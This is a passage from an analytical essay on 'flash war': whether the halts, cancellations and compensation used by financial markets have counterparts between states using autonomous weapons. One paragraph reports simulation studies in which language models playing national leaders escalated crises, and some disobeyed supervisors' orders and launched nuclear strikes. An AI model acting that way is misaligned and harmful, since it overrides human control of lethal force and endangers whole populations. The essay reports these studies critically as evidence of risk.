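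The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz built a theory on a similar idea in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). A state that cannot rely on anyone to rescue it has to look after itself. It may even refuse a deal that benefits both sides if its rival would gain more and could use the gain against it later. Waltz compared states to firms in a market, but noted that firms, unlike states, compete within limits set by governments. His examples included securities regulation and laws against shooting a competitor.

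The United Nations Security Council can order countries to stop fighting, and UN members have agreed to obey. But each of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto such an order. On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia vetoed a resolution that demanded its withdrawal. An exchange would have the same weakness if any of its five largest traders could block a trading halt, even when that trader's own program was causing the crash.

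Even when nobody uses a veto, the UN Security Council has no way to stop a war directly, as an exchange can stop trading by switching off its matching engine. The UN has no army, so the Council depends on its members to enforce its orders. In October 1973, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly sponsored a resolution that told Israel, Egypt and Syria, then 16 days into a war, to stop firing within 12 hours. Fighting on the Egyptian front continued for several more days while Israeli troops surrounded an Egyptian army.

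Other scholars reply that order doesn't require a ruler. In *The Anarchical Society* (1977), Hedley Bull argued that states share an interest in limiting violence, keeping agreements and respecting one another's possessions, and that diplomacy and international law developed to serve that interest. Robert Keohane argued in *After Hegemony* (1984) that international institutions can help states cooperate even if they can't punish anyone, because they let governments see who is keeping a promise and spare them from negotiating every deal from scratch.

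Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit computer programs that would play a simple game against one another many times. In each round, a program could cooperate or try to exploit its opponent. The winner, Tit for Tat, cooperated in the first round and then copied its opponent's previous move. In *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), Axelrod concluded that selfish players can learn to cooperate without any authority, provided they expect to meet again.

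These arguments explain why most borders are quiet most of the time. They apply less well to a fight that lasts minutes, because reputations form slowly and diplomats need time to talk. Keohane's main cases were trade, money and oil, where a government that discovers cheating can usually wait a month to respond. In a fast escalation, the useful parts of this order are those the rivals have set up beforehand.

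### Phone lines, naval rules and mediators

During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took so long that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had his final offer read out on the radio. The following June, the two governments agreed to install a direct line. This "hotline" was a teleprinter link rather than a telephone, so that each side would have an exact text to translate and consider.

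The hotline's first serious use came in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that US aircraft were flying towards the ship only to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet, so Moscow could check the message against what the aircraft did. Two days later, the Soviet premier used the same line to threaten military action if Israel did not stop its advance in Syria.

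A hotline also works only if somebody answers. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. An exchange can halt trading even if it can't reach the firm involved.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972, is meant to prevent dangerous encounters before anyone needs to call the other side. Their ships and aircraft had been cutting across each other's paths and practising attacks on each other. The agreement required crews to keep a safe distance, signal their intentions, and not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met every year to review complaints.

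Sean Lynn-Jones called the agreement "a quiet success for arms control" in the title of a 1985 article. Serious incidents did become rarer, but relations were also improving in 1972, so the agreement was probably not the only reason. In February 1988 Soviet ships still deliberately bumped two American warships off Crimea, in waters where the governments disagreed about the right to pass. Even so, the agreement shows that rivals can accept rules about dangerous behaviour while spying on each other and preparing for war.

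Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested in 2021 that states negotiate rules for autonomous ships and aircraft similar to the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. This seems one of the more promising ideas, because a program can follow a rule about distance more consistently than a tired crew can. Such rules resemble a price band more than a halt, since they block certain moves in advance and work even if no one recognises a crisis. However, the 1972 agreement also relied on captains to judge what the other side would find threatening, which is harder to program.

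India and Pakistan used a military phone line to end four days of fighting in May 2025. According to India's foreign secretary, Pakistan's director of military operations called his Indian counterpart at 3:35 p.m. Indian time on 10 May, and they agreed to stop firing at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations within hours, but the ceasefire then largely held. American officials had been pressing both governments to stop. Pakistan thanked the United States for mediating, while India insisted that the two armies had agreed to the ceasefire directly. It is therefore hard to tell how much the American pressure contributed.

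A strong mediator can offer aid, threaten sanctions or give a leader an excuse to back down. That makes it closer to an outside authority than a phone line is, but it still has to persuade. Such a mediator is least available in a crisis between the United States and China, the case that most worries writers on flash war, because no country is strong enough to pressure both.

The agreed stop came 85 minutes after the Indian and Pakistani officers' call, which is fast by diplomatic standards. In the E-Mini crash, CME's system took about a second to detect the cascade and stop trading. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Russian cyberattacks had knocked out some Ukrainian systems in seconds, and that an entire cyber conflict could unfold in minutes. He expected an exchange of missile salvos to last perhaps ten hours and a ground invasion at least several days. A phone line could therefore interrupt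 an invasion and possibly a missile exchange, but a cyber conflict might end before the officers could speak.

### The Petrov alarm

Even a message that arrives in time may not be believed. On the night of 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. The officer on duty near Moscow, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He distrusted the new system, and an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him. He called the radar stations that should have been able to detect missiles coming over the horizon, and they had detected none.

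Petrov later said he had thought the odds were about even. According to Scharre, he reported a malfunction, while according to Defense One, he simply did not pass on the alert. Either way, he was right not to report an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as missile launches.

The hotline had existed for 20 years by then, so Soviet officers could have asked the Americans whether they had launched anything. Scharre points out that the answer would have been worthless, because the United States would have denied attacking whether or not it had.

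Suppose the chance of an attack is 50 percent before the call. American officials are equally likely to deny an attack whether or not one is under way, so the chance is still 50 percent after they deny it. But if radars would have detected a real attack by that point nine times out of ten, and never give false alarms, a blank screen cuts the chance to about 9 percent (0.05 ÷ 0.55). Petrov's radars therefore gave him evidence that even an honest American official's denial could not.

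If an autonomous drone fired by mistake, its owner would call the rival state to say it was an accident, but so would a state that had attacked on purpose and wanted to delay the response. To be believed, the caller has to do something an attacker would not, such as pulling back other forces where the rival can see them. An exchange avoids this problem because it has its own record of every order, so it doesn't need to ask traders what they are doing.

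### Pausing as a game

Suppose two governments, A and B, both understand that their machines have started an accidental fight, and each must decide whether to pause its own attacks. The numbers below show how good each outcome is for A, then for B. They are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

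If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing too and 4 by continuing. If B continues, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by continuing. A does better by continuing in both cases, and so does B. They both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had paused. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Velez-Green saw in his imagined cyber conflict.

An exchange solves this by forcing everyone to pause at once, which puts them in the top-left box without requiring them to trust each other. A hotline does not help, because even if B could prove that it was about to pause, A would still gain by continuing.

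The result changes if continuing alone pays only 2, perhaps because B would notice quickly and resume before A had gained much.

| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A continues** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A prefers to pause if B pauses and to continue if B continues, so its choice depends on what it expects B to do. If B pauses with probability *p*, pausing gives A an average of 3*p*, and continuing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Pausing is better when *p* is above one half. If continuing while B paused gave A 2.5 instead of 2, A would need to be more than two-thirds sure that B would pause. If it gave A 3 or more, pausing would never be the better choice, however sure A was.

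Phone lines and agreements can help here, since they may make both sides confident enough to stop. But talk has a weakness even here, as the game theorist Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. A state that intends to continue gets 2 if its rival pauses and only 1 if its rival continues, so it would also promise to pause. A state's promise is more persuasive if its rival can quickly see whether the state has kept it.

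The right table for a real crisis depends mainly on how much a state could gain while its rival held still. Good defences, quick detection of cheating and short pauses all reduce that gain. A navy would lose very little by pausing for a few seconds, though those seconds could matter a great deal in a cyber conflict. The payoffs also depend on whether striking first would bring a decisive advantage, which varies with the weapons.

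Axelrod's tournament suggests that repeated encounters can also make pausing worthwhile. In the earlier table, a state scores 4 by continuing while the other pauses. Suppose each state pauses until the other fails to, and then never pauses again. A state that cheats gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) but loses 2 in every later round (1 instead of 3). If the chance of another round is always at least one in three, the expected loss is at least as large as the gain, so both can keep pausing. This may be true of neighbours who expect many small clashes, but not of a state that thinks it can win outright in the first round.

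### A circuit breaker for the battlefield

Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton propose treaties that would require every military AI system to contain a circuit breaker, so that states could not choose during a conflict whether to slow down. Their proposal for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law ties the breaker to an "escalation metric", a number that would rise as more combatants joined a fight, the front spread and new types of weapon appeared. If the number rose too fast, each side's autonomous weapons and the software that advises its commanders would pause or scale back their attacks. Surveillance would continue, so that commanders could see what was happening.

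The proposal addresses the right problem, since a breaker that stopped both sides together would put them in the top-left box. But an exchange's breaker works because the exchange produces the price and everyone sees the same price. In a war, no one produces a count of combatants that both sides accept. Each side would have to estimate it from its own sensors while the other hid its forces and jammed signals.

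Suppose the breaker trips when the metric reaches 100, and A's computers measure 104 while B's measure 96. A's weapons stop and B's carry on, which is the worst outcome for A. Small measurement errors would matter most near the threshold, when the breaker is needed. A neutral body could publish an official figure, but it would need access to both armies' data and a connection that neither could cut.

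The breaker would sit inside each state's own weapons, so each state would also have to trust that its rival had not disabled the rival's breaker. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that such commitments are hard to verify because the evidence lies in software and operating procedures. Outsiders can count missile silos, but no country will let a rival inspect its weapons' code, since that could reveal how to defeat them.

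Arms control has sometimes found ways around such secrecy. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors distinguished a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. They measured the neutrons coming from the warheads, so they didn't have to open the missile. Fujimoto and Benz see no comparable test for AI. Even if inspectors could read a program, an army could replace it after they left.

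Brown, Gould and Hamilton cite the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons as a precedent. It has verified the destruction of all the chemical weapons its members declared, but its inspectors worked on physical stockpiles over decades. A battlefield circuit breaker would have to work within seconds, during the attack. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013, and the organisation could investigate those attacks but not stop them.

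An aggressor might also stay below the threshold. In 2014, Russian soldiers without insignia seized Crimea with very little shooting, so a count of combatants, fronts and weapon types might barely have risen. Similarly, a steady fall in price can fail to trigger price bands.

Brown, Gould and Hamilton anticipate this objection in their Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposal. Their metric would try to capture subtler aggression, and defenders could respond in proportion. They argue that if defenders still lost some ground, that would be better than letting a skirmish grow into a wider war.

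That last point is reasonable when the skirmish is an accident, but much weaker when a state wants the territory. Such a state could seize an island quickly, then escalate on purpose to trigger the breaker and stop the counter-attack. An exchange can halt trading regardless of who is ahead, but a halt in a war favours whoever has just advanced. The exception for defenders would not fix this, because both sides usually claim to be defending themselves and there is no official to decide which one is. A more sensitive metric would catch more aggression, but it would also trigger the breaker more often during exercises and false alarms.

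A circuit breaker between states seems most workable when both mainly fear an accident and neither could gain much during a pause. A shared threshold could then help each side expect the other to stop, even without perfect verification. A state that hopes to win by continuing has little reason to sign an agreement or to leave the breaker switched on.

### Fail-safes that need no agreement

Scharre proposes that militaries build their own fail-safes, which need neither a treaty nor a rival's consent. He draws on two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft. In the first, on 24 March, the computer misidentified a British Tornado as a missile, and the operator approved the shot. The Army then kept the batteries on standby to prevent automatic firing.

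On 2 April one Patriot battery falsely detected an incoming missile. Its operator switched it from standby to ready without realising, or remembering, that it was in automatic mode. It fired at once and killed an American pilot. Scharre concludes that people are imperfect but valuable fail-safes. They could stop the Patriots after a single mistake, whereas a fully autonomous battery might have repeated the mistake until it ran out of missiles.

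The second accident also shows that a precaution can fail when a person misunderstands the machine. The Army could put its batteries on standby with little risk because Iraq's air force posed little threat. A state that paused alone against an equal opponent could receive the payoff of 0.

A state may not need to stop retaliating completely, though. Either bookseller on Amazon could have ended the price spiral by choosing a lower multiplier, and retaliation can work the same way. Under Tit for Tat, a single mistaken attack can lead to endless retaliation, so Axelrod suggested returning slightly less than one received.

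Suppose A's system responds to each cyberattack with one 0.9 times as large, and B's responds with one 1.05 times as large. Each exchange is then 0.945 times the size of the previous one, and after 20 exchanges the attacks have shrunk by about two-thirds. A has stopped the escalation without contacting B, signing a treaty or leaving itself defenceless. But if B's responses are 1.2 times as large, each exchange grows by 8 percent, and after 20 the attacks are more than four times their original size.

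A would therefore have to know roughly how B's system responds, which B keeps secret, or respond weakly enough to avoid escalation in most cases. If A always answered at half the strength of B's attack, the spiral would shrink as long as B answered with less than double the strength of A's. But a deliberate attacker would then face only a weak response. Real attacks are also hard to measure on one scale, so this calculation illustrates what restraint could do but is not a rule that could be programmed into a system.

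Letting a more capable AI decide would be faster than waiting for a person, but the published test results are discouraging. Fujimoto and Benz review a 2024 experiment in which five language models played national leaders in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. A 2025 study found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, some of which disobeyed their supervisors' orders and launched nuclear strikes. These results may not apply to today's models, which are far more capable, but the models in the 2025 study still had the problem despite reasoning better than the earlier ones.

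### What governments had agreed by late 2026

The firmest commitments concern nuclear weapons. In November 2024 US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control any decision to use them. France and the United Kingdom have made similar statements. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demanded human control over the systems that warn of nuclear attack and transmit launch orders, and urged nuclear states to publish policies to that effect.

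The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, but it is not binding and no nuclear-armed state voted for it. According to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The United States, France and the United Kingdom objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits. All three had already endorsed human control, so they seem to have objected more to the Assembly's demand than to the principle.

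The United States was blunter about a separate resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. The US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution only arranged informal talks, according to the United Nations, so a leading military power had rejected even a distant step towards the kind of control an exchange has.

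A pledge to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches may hold without enforcement. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that a state that thinks automated launch is unwise will avoid it whatever its rivals do. Unlike a pause in a fight, the policy doesn't leave a state exposed if others break their word. He would like Russia to join, and all the nuclear powers to explain what human control means in practice. There has been little movement on this. Donald Trump and Xi signed no agreements when they met in Beijing in May 2026 (Salát, *Much Ado About Nothing*), and AsiaNews (2026) reported no concrete developments on AI. China's account of the meeting did mention plans for more military dialogue (Free Press Journal, *Trump Xi summit focused on strategic stability despite limited major breakthroughs*).

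Autonomous weapons without nuclear warheads are closer to the flash-war scenario, and the commitments on them are weaker. Countries discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 members. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Campaigners hoped that a conference in Geneva that November would open negotiations on a binding treaty. The group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

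But the convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a decision (Associated Press, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

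An expert group will work on the text in 2027 and 2028. Governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding, and Russia and the United States can each veto that decision too.

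## Can an attack be recalled, undone or paid for?

Even if nobody can stop two states' weapons in time, the damage would matter less if the states could undo it. An exchange can cancel a trade because the shares and the money still exist and can be returned. States can also reverse some hostile acts, for instance by releasing money they have frozen. They cannot reverse a missile strike and can at most pay compensation, which they have usually done late, if at all.

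### Transfer and destruction

In the earlier example, a flash crash cost an investor $1,500 and the buyer of her shares gained $1,500, so their combined wealth did not change. If a missile sinks a $2 billion warship, the owner loses $2 billion and nobody gains a ship. If the attacker later paid the full $2 billion, the financial loss would move to the attacker, but the ship and the sailors who died would still be lost.

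Markets can destroy things too. Most of the $460 million Knight Capital lost went to the firms it traded with, but Knight nearly collapsed. Within a week it had to raise $400 million by giving investors most of the company, and the following year it merged with a rival. The bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers in September 2008 did far more harm. Lehman had about 25,000 employees, and as the financial crisis deepened, US unemployment rose from about 6 percent to 10 percent in a little over a year. Lehman's failure was only one of several causes of that rise, but what the unemployed would have produced is permanently lost, like a ship sunk in an attack.

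A bad trade initially moves money from one party to another, and it destroys value only if the loser then fails. That usually takes days, which gives an exchange time to cancel trades or a clearinghouse time to cover a default, whereas a military strike does its damage on impact.

### Hostile acts that a state can take back

Before a war, states often mobilise by calling up reservists and moving troops towards the border. A government can send them home. On 29 July 1914, Tsar Nicholas II cancelled Russia's general mobilisation hours after approving it, though he ordered it again the next day. Cancelling a mobilisation hurts nobody directly, but it leaves a state weaker if its rival stays mobilised.

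Freezing a rival's money is easier to reverse. The United States froze Iran's assets in November 1979, after Iranian students seized the US embassy in Tehran. In January 1981, Iran agreed to release its 52 hostages and the United States agreed to return the assets, as Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016) explains. Neither government wanted to act first, so Algeria's central bank held nearly $8 billion in an account in London until the hostages had left. A further $1 billion of Iranian money went into an account to pay American claims against Iran, and Iran promised to refill it whenever the balance fell below $500 million.

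This second account worked rather like the margin at a clearinghouse, so hostile states can sometimes accept such an arrangement. But the United States already controlled the money, and the negotiations took months. The reversal was also incomplete, because it could not undo the hostages' 444 days in captivity.

*Towards Reversible Cyberattacks* (Rowe, 2010) describes blockades and signal jamming as relatively reversible. The Soviet Union closed the land routes to West Berlin in June 1948 and reopened them in May 1949, and a jammed radio works again once the jammer is off. But harm done in the meantime may be permanent. People may die for lack of medicine during a blockade, and a pilot who loses navigation signals in bad weather may crash.

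Rowe, a computer scientist at the US Naval Postgraduate School, suggests designing cyberattacks so that the attacker can undo them. An attacker could encrypt the victim's files and hand over the key when the fighting ends, or hold back messages and deliver them later. The attacker could also display false error messages and eventually admit that nothing was broken. Another option is to scramble a program and record the steps, such as swapping two blocks of code and then adding 13 to every byte. Subtracting 13 from every byte and then swapping the blocks back would restore the program exactly.

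Here, however, the attacker decides whether to reverse the attack, whereas in a market the exchange decides whether to cancel a trade. Rowe therefore suggests that a neutral body such as the UN could hold the key. If two rivals had attacked each other, that body could repair their systems in alternating stages, so that neither recovered far ahead of the other. This would settle who goes first, much as the Algerian account did, but the attackers would have to hand over working keys to weapons they may prefer to keep secret.

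Restoring the data may also come too late. Rowe's example is an attack that delays a computer controlling a hospital respirator, which can kill the patient. A victim that cuts its internet connection blocks the repair along with the attack, and one that loads the wrong backup may have software that no key can fix. An order to stop may also take time to work. When Russia invaded Georgia in August 2008, attackers overloaded Georgian websites, as they had planned in advance. Rowe thinks that if Georgia had surrendered midway, the attacks would probably have continued for quite a while.

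Other cyberattacks cannot be reversed, even if the victim pays. In June 2017, Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that spread from Ukrainian accounting software to companies around the world. They demanded a ransom for a decryption key, but no working key existed. The US government put the damage at about $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers. It recovered within weeks, partly because a power cut had kept an office in Ghana offline, preserving a copy of essential data.

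A backup can restore lost data but can't repair broken machinery. The Stuxnet worm, which security researchers discovered in 2010, made uranium centrifuges in Iran spin until they broke. According to Carvelli in the US military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, the worm also spread worldwide and did irreversible damage beyond its target.

### Recalling bombers, destroying missiles

A bomber may need hours to reach its target, so its commanders can call it back. During the Cold War, American crews flew to an agreed point and turned round unless they received a coded order to go on, so a crew whose radio failed would return home instead of attacking.

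An intercontinental missile arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. A mistaken launch is a real danger because officers have only three or four minutes to decide whether a warning of attack is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

Missiles that carry nuclear warheads have no device that lets controllers destroy them in flight, although engineers know how to build one. *Air Force Destroys Ballistic Missile After Launch Failure* reports that in July 2011, US Air Force controllers blew up an unarmed Minuteman III shortly after a test launch because it had malfunctioned.

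Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, argued that it should be possible to destroy nuclear-armed missiles after an unauthorised launch. The United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a nuclear weapon involved in an accident or an unauthorised launch. But Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, could find no official US study of how to do this once a missile was in the air.

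In his design, radar or satellites would detect the launch and alert a control centre. If the launch was unauthorised, the centre would send a secret number to the missile by satellite, and the missile would destroy itself if the number matched one stored on board. The satellite's transmitter would need no more than 12 watts. Officials would have several minutes to decide, because they could destroy the warhead in space, where the explosion would do the least harm.

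Disarming the warhead by remote control would be simpler and cheaper. Frankel thought this was not enough, because the target country might retaliate unless it could see for itself that the danger was over. Even an ordinary explosion could be faked. One option was therefore to detonate the warhead in space at very low power, producing X-rays that satellites could detect. To produce them, an attacker would have to destroy its own missile, which a denial over a hotline would not require.

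The US Strategic Air Command refused to add the destruct mechanism to operational missiles because it feared the Soviets would find a way to blow them all up in flight, according to a passage by Eric Schlosser quoted in Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*.

Frankel's code is a string of 32 ones and zeros, which allows about 4.3 billion combinations, so an enemy with 100 guesses would have about a one in 43 million chance of finding it. Spies might still steal it. Frankel proposed splitting the codes among several sites and changing them regularly, but he conceded that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage. As a last safeguard, he added a second code that would permanently switch off the mechanism once leaders had made an irreversible decision to attack.

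This answers the objection for a deliberate war, but not for a launch ordered because of a false warning. Leaders would then want the mechanism to keep working for the 20 minutes or so in which they might discover their mistake. Frankel would allow this, but an enemy with stolen codes could use those 20 minutes too. A state therefore can't fully protect its missiles from stolen codes while keeping the chance to change its mind. Planners have so far cared more about making sure their missiles arrive.

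### What the law offers afterwards

After a strike, the injured state can turn to international law. The main statement of the rules is *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), drafted by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. Governments never made it a treaty, but courts often rely on it.

Under these articles, a state that breaks international law must make full reparation. This can include restitution, which is the legal equivalent of cancelling a trade, compensation for damage that has a financial value, and satisfaction, such as an apology or an admission of fault. Restitution comes first unless it is impossible, as it mostly is after a deadly strike, or would impose a burden out of all proportion to the benefit.

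Collecting the money is harder than establishing the duty to pay. Unlike a clearinghouse, an injured state usually holds no collateral, so it has to persuade the offender to pay or to accept a court's authority.

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when its crew mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for a warplane and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A year later, the US government offered about $250,000 for each wage-earner and $100,000 for each other passenger. It denied that international law obliged it to pay and delayed the payments to Iranian families until it could find an intermediary, according to *Crash compo. offered*, a news report in Papers Past.

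Iran had meanwhile taken the case to the International Court of Justice. The two governments settled in February 1996, more than seven and a half years after the attack. The International Court of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* assigns $61.8 million to the heirs of the 248 Iranian victims. Briscoe's *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet* reported that families would get $300,000 for a wage-earner and $150,000 for anyone else. At those rates, the total covers 164 wage-earners and 84 others. The United States expressed "deep regret" but did not admit to breaking the law. Iran's news agency said that another $30 million was for the aircraft, but US officials denied this.

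The sum for each victim seems to have depended on who was negotiating with whom, so a clearinghouse could hardly use such sums to calculate margin. In 1987, an Iraqi missile hit the American frigate *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Iraq later tentatively agreed to pay their families $27.3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq to Pay $27.1 Million to 37 Stark Victims’ Kin*. That is about $738,000 per sailor, roughly three times the average of $249,000 for the Iranian passengers.

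The victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait had more powerful help in collecting compensation. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq's army out in 1991, the UN Security Council set up a commission to compensate them from Iraq's oil export revenue. People, companies and governments filed about 2.7 million claims totalling $352.5 billion. The commission upheld about 1.5 million of them and awarded $52.4 billion, or 15 percent of the amount claimed, according to UN News' *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022). The largest award, $14.7 billion, went to Kuwait's state oil company, whose wells Iraqi troops had set on fire.

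Iraq initially had to give up 30 percent of its oil export revenue, and eventually 3 percent. Payments stopped from October 2014 to April 2018 while Iraq fought Islamic State, according to The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations* (2022). In January 2022, almost 31 years after the war, the commission paid out the last $629 million, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission pays out final compensation award* (2022).

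The commission could collect because Iraq had lost the war and depended on an export that the Security Council could control, and because no permanent member used its veto to protect Iraq. Ukraine has none of these advantages, since Russia is undefeated and can veto any Council resolution.

Ukraine and its supporters have therefore worked through the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that expelled Russia in 2022. In 2023 they set up a register where victims can record their losses. It had received 210,000 claims by late November 2026, according to *Ukrainians counting the cost of war* (Cunningham, 2026). The register can't decide what a claim is worth. A planned claims commission would do that, but it needs 25 ratifications and enough money to start work. By 6 October, ten states and the European Union had ratified its founding treaty, according to *International Claims Commission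 for Ukraine* (Council of Europe, 2026).

Ukrinform's *Claims Commission may issue first decisions in late 2026* reported that a Ukrainian official expected the commission's first decisions in late 2026 or early 2027. Even then, somebody would have to provide the money, and the treaty, published by the UK government as *Convention Establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2026), mentions a compensation fund only as a future possibility. Naiduk's *War compensations for Ukrainians* (2026) reported that Ukrainian victims had received no compensation after more than four years of war.

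The obvious source of compensation is the roughly $300 billion in Russian central bank reserves that Western governments froze in 2022. Governments can still reverse the freeze, but if they gave the money to victims, they could no longer offer to return it in exchange for peace. Under the 2001 articles on state responsibility, states should also prefer reversible measures when they respond to another state's wrongdoing.

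### India's stray missile

On 9 March 2022, the Indian air force accidentally launched a cruise missile, probably a BrahMos, during maintenance and inspection. Pakistani radar picked it up at 6:43 p.m. local time. The missile crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It apparently had no self-destruct mechanism, so the crew could not abort the flight, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022).

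India then did little to limit the consequences. It apparently did not use its military hotline to Pakistan and took two days to publicly admit the launch. Pakistan suspended flights for nearly six hours and reportedly kept frontline bases on high alert until 14 March. War on the Rocks' *The Curious Case of the Accidental Indian Missile Launch* cites reports that Pakistan considered retaliating, and perhaps prepared to, until it inspected the crash site and found no meaningful damage.

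The missile carried no warhead. It damaged a wall in a residential area but hurt nobody, according to DW's *India fires officers for Pakistan missile mishap* (2022). In South Asian Voices' *SAV Q&A with Frank O’Donnell*, the analyst noted that the two countries were not in a crisis at the time, and that the absence of Indian military movements or intercepted messages also suggested an accident. Pakistan could therefore conclude that the launch was an accident without relying on India's word.

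The episode ended without help from any outside authority because Pakistan chose not to respond, so even an irreversible act need not start a spiral. But Pakistani officers had time to examine the wreckage. The missile spent less than four minutes in Pakistani airspace, and an automated system built to return fire within that time would have done so before anyone could know the missile was unarmed. The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation* reports that India's government later told a court the accident could have led to war.

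Christopher Clary, the political scientist who wrote the War on the Rocks article, suggested that both countries aim their missiles by default at empty areas such as the Thar Desert. The United States and Russia similarly agreed in 1994 to point their long-range missiles at the open ocean. A missile launched by mistake still could not be recalled, but it would probably hit empty land.

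## Does having no way back make rivals more careful or more dangerous?

An officer who cannot recall a missile has good reason to be sure before launching it, but he also has good reason to launch quickly if he expects enemy missiles to destroy his own. Permanent damage gives rivals both motives, and which is stronger depends largely on what a state could lose while it waits.

### The value of waiting

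In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed why irreversible decisions call for extra caution. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the argument with a forest that could be cleared for farmland. Clearing it can't be undone, but an owner who waits can still clear it next year, when they may know more about what the forest is worth.

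Suppose the owner of a forest would earn $120 million by clearing it today. If kept, the forest is equally likely to be worth $200 million or $20 million, and a survey next year will show which. Its average value is $110 million, so an owner who must make a final choice today clears it. An owner who can wait for the survey will keep the forest if it is worth $200 million, and otherwise clear it a year late for, say, $110 million. Waiting is therefore worth $155 million on average, $35 million more than clearing today.

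The owner doesn't have to dislike risk to benefit from waiting, because the gain comes from using new information. Waiting wouldn't help if the survey revealed nothing. The OECD chapter also describes a harder case, in which waiting also does permanent damage. A government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it can't get back, but the planet warms in the meantime.

Pakistan was in the easier position when India's stray missile landed in 2022 because it lost little by inspecting the wreckage before deciding whether to retaliate. Petrov's call to the radar stations was also valuable as a check before deciding how to respond.

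### Caution from the fear of nuclear war

Nuclear deterrence relies on the prospect of irreparable loss. In *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that neither superpower could win a nuclear war in any useful sense, because each could destroy the other even after being attacked. Both therefore had strong reasons to avoid crises and to compromise when one occurred.

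But a threat to destroy both sides is hard to believe, since carrying it out would be suicidal. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling answers this problem by comparing the brink of war to a curved slope rather than the edge of a cliff (Schelling, 1980). People on the slope may slip despite their best efforts and drag down the rival roped to them. Similarly, a small fight can frighten both sides even if neither would ever choose a nuclear war, because neither fully controls where the fight will lead.

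One of Schelling's examples is a 1 percent risk of disaster for every week that a rival refuses to give in. Over a year the risk reaches about 41 percent, so the rival has good reason to settle early. Schelling called the deliberate creation of such risks brinkmanship. It works only if nobody can reliably stop the escalation. A dependable circuit breaker between states would make an accidental war less likely, but it would also remove some of the fear that keeps states from starting small fights.

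The United States and the Soviet Union never fought an open war against each other, which fits the theory. But we can't tell from one rivalry over about four decades how much of this was due to caution and how much to luck. Nuclear weapons may also make limited fighting look safer, if each side trusts the other to stop in time. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and fought a war in the mountains of Kargil the following year.

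### Do market protections encourage risk?

If the fear of permanent loss makes people careful, protection from loss could make them careless. Economists call this moral hazard.

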